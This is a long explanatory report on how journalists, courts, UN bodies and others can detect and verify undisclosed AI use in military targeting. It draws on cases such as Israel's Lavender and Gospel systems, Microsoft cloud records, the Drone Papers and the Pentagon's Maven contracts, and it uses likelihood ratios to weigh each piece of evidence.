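# How outsiders can detect and verify undisclosed AI use in military targeting

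## What has to be detected, and why it leaves so little trace

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Computers have helped with parts of this work for decades. In 2017 the United States began Maven, a programme that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to military imagery, and since then software has taken on more of the target selection. It can pick possible targets out of video and phone data, rank them and suggest a weapon for each. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, describes broadly similar systems used in Gaza, Ukraine and the American campaign against Iran.

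Armed forces sometimes talk about their AI in general terms but seldom say which strikes involved it, and the precise uses remain "shrouded in secrecy", as Newcastle University (2026) put it in March. This secrecy matters because the law of armed conflict requires anyone who plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Whether an officer met that duty depends partly on what a program had already done and how carefully the officer checked its output.

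An outsider is someone with no authorised access to a force's targeting records, such as a journalist, a judge or a rival government's analyst. Outsiders who try to establish whether the force has used undisclosed AI in targeting are doing what arms control specialists call verification. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), following United Nations bodies, defines this as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Verification can also test whether an army is telling the truth.

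### One target through the cycle

In a hypothetical case, an air force suspects that its enemy stores rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. The targeting cycle in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* and the NATO cycle that Sari (2026) describes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* both have six phases.

The cycle begins with a commander's objective, in this example to end rocket fire on a nearby base. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, regard AI support for goals at this level as more aspiration than reality, though computer wargames may influence those goals indirectly.

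The warehouse enters the file in the second phase, target development. An analyst watching drone video might notice lorries backing up to it at night. A program trained to recognise vehicles, which is the sort of job Maven does, might flag the same lorries in footage that nobody had time to watch. Another program might connect a suspect's phone to the address. Reporters have described Israel's Habsora system, also called the Gospel, as cross-checking phone, imagery and location data in roughly this way before it raises an alert. Whichever method the air force uses, the result is an entry on a list of candidate targets, giving the building's location, appearance and function.

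Staff then look for reasons to remove the entry from the list. In vetting, intelligence specialists check the quality of the information behind it. Validation means asking whether the warehouse still matters to the enemy and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. As Sari notes, judging the credibility of a piece of intelligence is hard to automate, but tools that search other data for corroboration increasingly inform validation. If the warehouse passes both checks, staff put it on the joint target list and rank it against other targets. AI tools reportedly help with the ranking too.

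In the third phase, planners match a weapon to the building and estimate the damage. Software can recommend a munition or estimate harm to the neighbours. In the fourth phase, the commander approves the ranked list and assigns aircraft, perhaps using a program that shows which ones are free. The fifth phase is the mission itself. Before releasing a bomb, the crew must satisfy themselves that the building is the validated one, a step called positive identification, and software can help them find and track it. In the sixth phase, analysts compare images from before and after the strike to decide whether to strike again, and damage-detection programs can do part of that comparison.

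Now suppose the enemy loads the rockets onto a truck and drives off. There is no time for the full procedure, so the air force switches to what doctrine calls dynamic targeting, a shorter version for targets that appear late or move. In *What is the kill chain*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It says that getting from an observer's sighting to the first shot used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer when done by hand. The ministry now runs a recognition system over more than 100,000 video streams a month and says the system identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time. According to the ministry, AI mainly shortens each step without replacing any, and a person still makes the final decision to fire.

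So "did AI choose this target?" may have no single answer. A program could have found the warehouse while people did everything else, or an informant could have found it and a program moved it from fortieth place on the target list to third.

### Advice to an officer, or a weapon that selects

All the software in the warehouse example is decision support, meaning that it finds, ranks or recommends, and a person decides. In Sari's account, at least one human decision always comes between such a system's output and the use of force. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, usually by comparing what its sensors detect with a target profile that people defined beforehand. If the air force sent an armed drone to circle above the road and attack any vehicle matching the profile of a rocket truck, the drone would be an autonomous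 weapon. People would have chosen the category of target and the stretch of road, but the drone would select which truck to attack.

An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI in the modern sense. The American Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement, entered service in 1980, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. The hardware also doesn't always show whether a system is autonomous. Their example is the Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself, and the launcher would look the same in a photograph either way.

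American commanders draw a similar line in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, distinguishing AI that supports the sequence leading to a strike from AI that controls it. In practice, Sari observes, automated processes may narrow an operator's decision to one of confirmation. When an officer only ever confirms, support becomes hard to distinguish from control.

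Where an outsider should look depends on this distinction. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a rocket truck, the error leads directly to an attack, and its cause is on board the weapon. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a person accepts it, and the evidence stays in a headquarters. Most of the software that armed forces now use to automate target selection is decision support, but the main diplomatic forum, a UN expert group, deals with autonomous weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft definition that its chair circulated in June covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, which excludes software that only puts a warehouse on a target list.

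### Four different claims

"The army used AI" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion in public argument comes from sliding between them.

| Claim | What it means for the warehouse | Evidence that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | The air force has target-finding software | A contract, a delivery record, an official announcement |
| Campaign use | It used the software in the war in which it bombed the warehouse | A commander's statement, usage figures |
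| Strike-level use | The software's output helped to select this warehouse or shape the attack on it | The target's own file, a witness who handled it |
| Nominal review | People approved the software's output with little checking | Timed approval records, testimony about what officers checked |

If software helped to select the warehouse, the air force used it in the campaign and had the software or at least access to an ally's. But proof that the air force had the software, or even used it in the campaign, would not show that it helped to select the warehouse, because forces buy some systems that they never field and use others in only some of their strikes.

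In March 2026, weeks into the war with Iran, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. His statement is about as good a source as an outsider could hope for on whether AI was used in the campaign, but it did not establish that AI had any part in the 28 February strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which by Iran's count killed at least 168 people. When Chatham House published *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) on 27 March, nobody had confirmed or ruled out a role for AI in that strike, and Democratic senators had written to the Secretary of War to ask.

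Whether human review is nominal depends on what the reviewers do, so evidence about software hardly bears on it. The best-known account concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for nominating suspected militants. Officers told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, and in many cases only confirmed that the target was male. No contract or strike map could have revealed that. Nor does the use of software determine how careful the review is, since an officer can approve a human analyst's list without checking it or spend a day testing a program's suggestion. Cooper's assurance that humans "will always make final decisions" rules out an autonomous weapon but not nominal review, because a person could make the final decision after 20 seconds of attention or 20 hours.

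### Who is looking, and what they can reach

Reporters get detailed accounts of what appeared on the screen more often than any other outsiders, from sources such as an officer with a bad conscience or an engineer with a grievance. But reporters cannot compel anyone to talk, and they usually have to hide their sources' identities, so readers cannot judge how much a source was in a position to see.

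Casualty recorders such as Airwars start with the strike itself, and piece together its date, place and victims from local reports, photographs, relatives and official statements. They may know more than the attacking force about who died in the warehouse, but they don't know how it got onto the target list unless someone else tells them. Partnerships with technical researchers try to fill that gap. On 28 July 2026, Airwars and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a joint report, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, which covers both how AI targeting systems work and the harm to civilians.

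Only a court can order a party to hand over records. Governments resist such orders by claiming national security, and a claimant may need some evidence of AI use before a judge will order disclosure. International courts also depend heavily on states to cooperate. UN missions have a mandate and sometimes access to the ground, so they can interview survivors and examine wreckage. A UN panel of experts, for instance, reported in 2021 on the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya. But UN missions must usually ask the force for its files, and the force can refuse.

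Legislators control money, hold hearings and can demand closed briefings. The senators' letter about Minab is a typical first step. If a minister answers in secret, the legislator is no longer an outsider on that point but cannot repeat the answer, so the public may learn nothing. Rival intelligence services may come closest to the actual targeting records, through intercepted messages, agents and captured equipment. Publishing the proof could expose their sources, so the public often gets an assertion without the supporting evidence. These services also have strong reason to accuse an enemy falsely.

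These outsiders often rely on one another's findings. Human Rights Watch, which has its own investigators, relies on +972 Magazine for the details of Lavender and on the UN panel for the Libyan drone. This is sensible, but it means that a claim that appears in a dozen respectable documents may have only one source.

### Why the trace is faint

Suppose an analyst finds one warehouse and a program finds another, and the same aircraft drops the same type of bomb on each. From the craters, fragments, serial numbers and satellite pictures, an investigator can identify the weapon and perhaps its maker. She cannot determine from them which warehouse the program found, because none of the software was in the bomb.

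Outsiders also can't tell from a strike's accuracy whether AI was used. A wrong target may come from a faulty algorithm, an old map or a tired analyst, and a precise strike may not involve AI. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) discussion of the Iran war, one speaker said an Iranian drone that hit hotels in Dubai had precise coordinates, perhaps with Russian or Chinese help, but no AI.

Autonomous weapons are at least physical objects that an inspector can examine, but the examination may reveal little. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same type. A vehicle's sensors may be visible while the algorithm that uses their data is not. The owner can also change the software after an inspection.

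Mittelsteadt groups the obstacles to verification under complexity, invisibility and secrecy. Machine learning produces code that even skilled engineers struggle to read. It has no visible markers, and no standard set of parts reveals its presence. Competition makes states and companies guard their algorithms. He was writing about machines such as drones, which an inspector can in principle open up. Decision-support software in a headquarters is harder still to verify, because a rival cannot recover and dismantle it as it could a downed drone.

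Armed forces classify target files whether people or software produced them, so we would expect a refusal to discuss a target even if no AI had been involved. The supplier of an AI system may also treat its training data or error rate as a trade secret.

Even people inside the force may know only part of how a target was chosen. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes the typical system as several algorithms chained together, each passing its flaws to the next. A pilot who receives coordinates or a lawyer who sees a summary may not know that the first hint of the warehouse came from a program, and so could honestly but wrongly say that no AI was used on that target. Human Rights Watch warns that an unreliable inference may be invisible to the user at the time and in later reports.

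### When the AI is less than advertised

Armies often boast about their AI because speed and novelty impress allies, enemies and finance ministries. Suppliers do too, because they have products to sell. Lamberth and Scharre suspected in 2023 that much of the rhetoric about military AI did not match what armed forces were spending on it. The gap has surely narrowed since then, but the incentive to exaggerate remains, and Human Rights Watch believes suppliers now repeat and amplify official claims of urgency.

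Project ASGARD, a British targeting system, shows how announcements can mislead. At a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, its backers presented it as able to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and so help double the army's lethality, but it was still a prototype. Someone who read only the announcement might conclude that Britain had used the system in a campaign, when the evidence showed only that Britain had it and had tested it. Sales material calls for even more caution. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the right munition for a target, and they cite a 2024 Intercept article whose headline called the advice in the advertisement "worthless".

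Journalists and commentators can also overstate AI's role. Many quickly labelled the campaign against Iran "the first AI war". SETA argues in *The Iran Case and Evolution of AI in Battlefield Operations* that the label does not fully capture reality, since armed forces had been refining the same uses on other fronts for some time. Such exaggeration can let a commander blame a bad strike on "the algorithm", which draws attention away from whoever set the rules for using it.

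Detection is difficult partly because people use the word "AI" inconsistently. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes between software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and the "last mile" guidance that takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator. A newspaper might call all three AI targeting, while an army can deny using "AI" because it classes its tool as a database. Human Rights Watch says that only some of the Israeli digital tools it studied in Gaza use AI. It is more useful for an outsider to ask what the software did to the warehouse's file than whether the software counts as AI.

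### How much a piece of evidence should count

Since direct proof is rare, outsiders mostly have to combine weak signs, and there is a standard rule for doing that. It works with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, or even odds. The rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds one gave the claim before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds one should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Even impressive-looking evidence barely changes the odds if it is about equally likely in both cases, because its ratio is then near 1.

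The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. The claim is that software helped to select the warehouse. Suppose an investigator knows that software nominated about half the targets in the campaign, and knows nothing else about this one. The investigator can then reasonably start with even odds that the claim is true.

After weeks in the procurement archive, she finds a contract for targeting software. She puts the probability of finding such a contract at 0.9 if the air force used AI in this strike and 0.8 if it didn't, since it could have bought the software and used it elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. This raises the odds that the air force used AI in the strike from 1 to 1.125, and the probability from 50% to 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or about 53%.

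Now suppose that instead of the contract she finds a well-placed witness, an officer who worked on the warehouse's file and describes the alert that started it. Such witnesses are scarce even when the story is true, so the probability of finding one might be 0.30. A detailed and credible account would be much less likely if the story were false, perhaps 0.02, which makes the witness strong evidence. The ratio is 15, so even odds become 15 to 1, or about 94%.

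The contract is better evidence that the air force possesses the software at all. The probability of finding such a contract might be 0.9 if the air force has the software and 0.03 if it does not, a likelihood ratio of 30. The ratio depends on both the evidence and the claim, so calling a document "strong" makes sense only if the claim is specified. A vendor's boast that its product "powers" a campaign is, like the contract, weak evidence of strike-level use, because the vendor would probably say it whether or not the product was used that way.

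Failing to find an insider witness is only mild evidence that AI was not used. If the probability that no witness appears is 0.70 when AI was used and 0.98 when it was not, the likelihood ratio is about 0.71, and the investigator's belief that AI was used falls from 50% to roughly 42%.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. If software had nominated only one target in ten, the prior odds would be 1 to 9, and the same excellent witness would bring the probability to 62.5%. Two careful people can hear the same testimony and disagree because they began with different views of how common the practice was. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely in a real case, but the rule is still useful because an investigator who applies it has to ask how likely the evidence would be if she were wrong.

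Multiplying ratios is safe only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If three newspapers carry the officer's account, counting them as three witnesses gives 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 to 1, which is near certainty. But if all three got it from the same officer, the correct figure is still 15 to 1.

Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the US military had reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in its attack on Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, repeated the claim that Claude had aided targeting inside the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software through which the US military uses Maven's output, and attributed it to "reporting". These accounts may be two independent pieces of evidence or only one. Finding out requires tracing each account back to the person who saw something. If a second newspaper calls the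 same officer as the first, it confirms that the officer exists and made the claim, but not that the claim is correct.

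## Insiders and leaked documents

Much of what the public knows about AI in the Gaza war comes from a small group of Israeli intelligence officers and one journalist, Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. His first investigation, in November 2023, covered the Gospel, a system that marks buildings for attack, and his second, in April 2024, revealed Lavender, which marks people.

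To turn an account like this into evidence, a reporter first works out what the speaker could have seen. An officer from a target room can describe what appeared on his screen and how long he looked at it. He may know little about how engineers trained the program, and he can give the total number of people it marked only if someone told him. The reporter then looks for another person who saw the same thing and did not hear about it from the first. Documents help because someone wrote them before the dispute began, for colleagues who did not need persuading. The army's reply is also evidence. If a spokesman disputes how officers used a system but not that they had it, outsiders can stop arguing about whether it exists.

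### What the officers described

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some of them from the air force. They described a program that searches surveillance data and recommends, among other things, the homes of suspected militants. One had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 to speed up target production with AI. He said the staff worked through a checklist and felt under pressure to produce as many targets as possible. A former officer said a person looked at every target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it.

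For +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Abraham spoke to six intelligence officers who had all served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. He identifies several by a letter and calls one, B., a senior officer, but gives no exact ranks. According to the officers, engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and the program looked for the same traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The army chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. Officers then entered names into tracking programs such as Where's Daddy?, which sent an alert when a marked man went home, and aircraft bombed the house, usually at night.

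Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. B. described this as a peak, because the total rose and fell with the threshold. He said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short, and that Lavender began to flag policemen and civil defence workers when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly. The figure is therefore the number of people Lavender flagged at its widest setting, not the number the army attacked.

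The officers also reported a 10% error rate, which they said came from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale. Sampling error is the smaller problem with the 10% figure. If the sample had 300 names, the true error rate at that setting would probably lie between 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000.

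The standard the checkers used to judge a result correct matters more. They presumably compared Lavender's choices with the army's intelligence, using the army's definition of an operative. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender complained that this definition was loose and that the training data included civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold also does not give the error rate at a lower one.

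The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, describing his own work. Other officers supported the broader point that the army required no check on a junior suspect beyond confirming that he was male, which an officer could do by listening to his voice. B. said that officers still had to assess the likely harm to civilians before each strike. He therefore spent the 20 seconds checking whether the person was a suitable target, and other steps followed before the strike.

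The Guardian also published the Lavender accounts, but +972 had shared them with it (Fortune, 2024), so its article added no witnesses to the original six. The seven Gospel sources and six Lavender sources may be fewer than thirteen people, since the same person could appear in both articles.

The six sound like separate people, partly because they disagree. One said the army would accept killing 20 civilians alongside a junior militant, and another said 15. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war. But the army reportedly gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and another officer said that everyone on them went into the tracking programs some weeks after that. Witnesses who had agreed on a story would probably have matched their dates. But the disagreement over dates affects the central allegation, because if E.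 is right, much of the bombing took place before the army dropped the checks.

Their motives were mixed. One officer said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. People seldom invent a confession like that, but a man who has approved so many strikes may find it a relief to say that a machine chose them. B. said he talked partly because he had come to think the policy endangered Israelis. Not all six opposed the software. B. said it had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

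### What the army accepts and what it denies

Before the Lavender story, the Israeli army had advertised its target software. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told Ynet in 2023 that an AI-assisted "machine" had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had once produced 50 in a year. On 2 November 2023 the army's spokesman announced that the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Around the same time, Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported that the army's Target Directorate was producing about 150 targets a day and described a new app that immediately assigned munitions to them. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that by December the military was claiming that AI was selecting many of its targets in real time and reducing civilian casualties.

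The Israeli army (IDF) changed its tone when the Guardian asked about Lavender. It said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants, and not a list of people cleared for attack. The army also denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a talk given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch. The officer described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that in 2021 it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads. +972 obtained the footage and the slides. Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined the talk and believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

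In the technique, called positive-unlabelled learning, engineers label a group of people whom the army already suspects, leave everyone else unlabelled, and have the program score the others by how closely they resemble that group. The lecturer may have wanted to impress his audience, but he was speaking eight months before the war and was not responding to an allegation. His account is strong evidence that the army had such a tool and had used it. The army's later denial could still be literally true, because it was written in the present tense and the army may use "identify" only for the analyst's final judgment.

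The army made its case more fully in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which it first published in June and last updated on 19 October 2026. According to this account, the Gospel suggests physical objects that deserve an analyst's attention. The analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Lavender organises existing intelligence about people, and an entry in it cannot be the only basis for treating someone as a target. The army says it is "completely false" that either tool selects targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike unlawfully.

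Denying that Lavender is autonomous does not answer the officers' complaint that people approved its choices with hardly a look. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observed that the army did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

| Claim | What the army accepts | What rests on unnamed officers |
|---|---|---|
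| Possession | It has both tools, and calls Lavender a database | Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 |
| Campaign use | Its analysts use both in their work on armed groups in Gaza | Lavender marked up to 37,000 people and played a central part in the early bombing |
| Strike-level use | Nothing about any particular strike | Many attacks on family homes began with a Lavender score |
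| Nominal review | Nothing: it says an analyst must examine each target independently | For junior suspects, officers checked only that the target was male |

Even if everything the officers said is true, a family that lost its home in October 2023 cannot learn from the article whether a program had scored someone who lived there. The strikes the officers discussed by name were attempts to kill brigade and battalion commanders, but they said the army relied on Lavender mainly to target junior men.

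*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that nobody could fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. This is true of the error rate and the time spent on review. But outsiders can judge whether the tools exist and whether analysts used them in Gaza, because the army has described both in public.

### Evidence from a website and a supplier

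Some later corroboration came from the Israeli military's evacuation website, where in May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data carelessly left in the source code. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures, the presence of Israeli troops and a running count of attacks. It resembled a system for monitoring the evacuation that journalists had seen at a headquarters in Beersheba, and the troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the army did with it. Separately, it confirmed that the army had a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but it confirmed no other technical details and could not document when or where the army had used any of these tools.

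In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the Israeli army's computing centre, told about 100 people from the military and industry that the army was using commercial cloud and AI services. Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data for its incursion* reported that +972 and Local Call had obtained an audio recording. She credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza while the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services appeared on a screen behind her. Because she was a senior official describing her own department to colleagues, the recording is better evidence of AI use in the campaign than almost anything an anonymous source could offer.

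Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) saw internal Microsoft data for their Associated Press (AP) report, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. They reported that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI products had reached nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. The 200-fold rise may partly reflect a very low starting point. The volume of use also doesn't show what the products were used for, because an army can translate captured battle plans and routine contracts with the same tool.

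An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP reporters that the army used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, and that analysts could check the results against the army's own targeting systems. One officer said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The company's figures make these accounts more credible, and the accounts explain why the figures matter. Together they show that the army used commercial AI in intelligence work close to targeting, though they do not connect it to an identifiable strike. The army would not answer detailed questions but told the AP that its AI tools "make more targets faster", without any loss of accuracy.

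This investigation began with protests by employees at Microsoft and Google. GIJN's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare*, which the British journalist Iain Overton wrote for an international network of investigative reporters, warns that activist employees are not neutral witnesses. They may still have screenshots, emails and internal records that others can verify. An employee's anger doesn't make a copied usage figure less accurate, but it may affect which figures the employee chooses to copy.

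In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) responded to the concerns by saying that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, after interviews with dozens of employees. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did in government clouds run by other suppliers. Microsoft was therefore almost as likely to find no evidence of misuse there if it had occurred as if it had not.

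A more specific leak followed on 6 August 2025, when the Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that the army was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to GIJN, the outlets described millions of calls and said the army had used them to plan air strikes and arrests. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, under the law firm Covington & Burling, because the report contained "additional and precise allegations". In September Microsoft said it had found evidence for parts of the story, including the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit in the ministry.

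This partly reversed the May finding, and it came from a party with no obvious wish to confirm the story. But the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and had not opened the customer's files, so they could confirm that the ministry was using the storage and the AI services but did not know what was on the recordings. Any link between a particular call and a particular bombing still rested on the Guardian's sources.

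By then, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials told local media that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data first, according to the legal publication Lawfare. An exposé can thus prompt the owner of the evidence to move it out of reach of the one outside party that might have examined it.

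### Approval charts and what they leave out

Leaked documents can also describe the targeting process itself. In 2015 The Intercept published the Drone Papers, classified American documents about drone killings. They show what an outsider can learn from a military's internal slides, although they predate Maven and are not about AI. Staff summarised a suspect on what they called a baseball card, with data on his connections and habits. The documents suggested a single chain of approval up to the president, though The Intercept cautioned that its set was not comprehensive.

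Such a chart can show an outsider who was supposed to approve a strike, but not how long anyone looked at the baseball card or whether an official ever sent one back.

A table of results in the same collection was more revealing. Over five months in north-eastern Afghanistan, American operations killed 155 people, only 19 of whom were the intended targets. The military classified at least 136 others as "enemies killed in action". The table nevertheless listed a success rate of 70%, because whoever compiled it divided the 19 hits by the number of operations, which must have been about 27. Dividing by the number of people killed gives 12%. A manual would not have contained this discrepancy, which arose because somebody had to report results to a superior and chose a flattering denominator.

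The slides also described strikes that targeted a phone's SIM card as a stand-in for its owner. Nearly a decade later, B. described the same weakness in Gaza. He said that if a suspect gave his phone to his son or brother, that person could be bombed along with his family.

For AI targeting in Israel, the closest equivalents are the Unit 8200 slides and a book, *The Human-Machine Team*, published under a pen name in 2021. Both +972 Magazine and Human Rights Watch attribute the book to the commander of Unit 8200. The author proposed a "target machine" that would learn from hundreds or thousands of clues, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones. He complained that humans were a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets, but he still left the decision to attack to a person. The Unit 8200 lecturer likewise said that the unit set the threshold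 and that people of "flesh and blood" made the decisions.

The IDF's public account of its targeting rules is the closest thing to a published Israeli manual on AI in targeting. In it, the IDF describes a standard operating procedure under which a trained analyst identifies every target, an authorised officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF repeatedly states what officers must do and what its regulations do not permit, but gives no minimum time for the analyst's examination and no figure for how often analysts reject a suggestion.

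Rules of this kind describe the intended procedure, but practice can differ. An officer who listened to a voice for 20 seconds could record that he had reviewed the target. Procedures also tend to assume adequate time and staff, whereas B. remembered superiors shouting for more targets. Commanders can suspend a rule by an order that never enters the manual, which is roughly what the officers say happened about two weeks into the war. A copy of that order would be better evidence of whether review was nominal than the full text of the procedure, but Abraham reported the order from testimony. The rules can still help outsiders, because an investigator who knows that a second officer must approve every target can ask for that officer's name and the time of the approval.

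### Barisha, seven years later

Some disclosures come long after the event. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Helicopters fired on their vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

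Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Nobody outside the programme could have told Barakat this at the time. The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, the year Katrina Manson's book on the programme came out.

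Few disclosures support a claim of strike-level use as directly as this one, which gives a date, a place and named victims. Ordinary reporting had not produced this evidence. NPR, the American public radio network, interviewed Barakat within weeks and kept investigating. The US military rejected his claim, opened a second review after NPR's reporting, and never released the results. The reporters knew who had died and where, but in 2019 they had little reason to ask how a computer had assessed the vehicle.

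The disclosure shows that a commander made the decision, but not what he saw of the software's detection, whether anyone rechecked the video, or how many seconds they had for the review. Shabibi also points to research showing that armed forces introduced many such systems years before the public knew. The absence of AI from the public record is therefore poor evidence that AI played no part in a given American strike in Iraq or Syria from that period.

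### Who talks and who stays silent

Israeli reporters must submit articles on sensitive security subjects to a military censor before publication. The censor can remove details without readers knowing, so when a report from Israel omits the name of a unit or the date of an order, the source may not have known it or the censor may have cut it. Clearance is not evidence that a story is true, because the censor's job is to protect secrets, not to check facts.

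Some people who defend the army also speak anonymously. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a later Washington Post investigation, cites an Israeli intelligence official who said that the Gospel and other AI tools do not make decisions autonomously. Readers are no better able to check this official's account than B.'s.

Almost no comparable testimony has come from Russia or China. GIJN's guide points to secret Russian and Chinese military documents exposed by The Insider, an investigative outlet. According to the guide, they concern the partnership between the two states, including plans to disrupt or destroy the Starlink satellite network and to trade Russian battlefield experience for Chinese technology. The documents are valuable intelligence about intentions, but they do not include an officer's account of how a name or a building got onto a target list.

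Outsiders can infer very little from this silence. If they thought there was a 50% chance that a Russian unit selected targets with software, and such use had only a 2% chance of producing a public witness, hearing nothing would lower their estimate to 49.5%. Silence about a major Israeli system would be stronger evidence that none was in use, since Israeli officers have repeatedly talked to reporters. The public record is therefore uneven, and ranking armies by the number of published accounts of their AI targeting would largely reflect how safely their officers can talk.

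## Contracts, budgets and company records

Outsiders can learn something about a military's targeting software from contracts, even if no insider has described it. Chinese officers do not discuss theirs with reporters, but Chinese units publish requests for such software when they want companies to bid. American and British procurement offices also publish notices.

Researchers usually begin with a tender, in which a force invites bids, or an award notice, which names the winner and a price. They read the statement of work, which lists what the supplier must deliver, and try to find out which unit will use the product. Later contract modifications show whether the purchase grew, and a list of subcontractors may show who made the important parts. Notices are short, so researchers fill the gaps from other records. A job advertisement may name the headquarters where an engineer will work, and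 an export filing may name the receiving country. Companies also describe their products to investors and at trade fairs, often in more detail than the customer does.

### Following Maven through the record

On 29 May 2024 the US Department of Defense announced a five-year contract worth up to $480 million with the data company Palantir for the Maven Smart System. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data, lists it under the number W911QX-24-D-0012. The number is useful because it stays the same when officials rename a product or move a programme to another office.

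The contract's published description covers "production of the maven smart system" and a prototype user interface, and mentions neither AI nor targeting. An Army contracting office in Maryland awarded the contract, but the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office funded it, which is a better clue to its purpose. Neither office is the system's user. The announcement left work locations to be set with each order, and the main place of work on record is Palo Alto, California, which was Palantir's address rather than a military headquarters.

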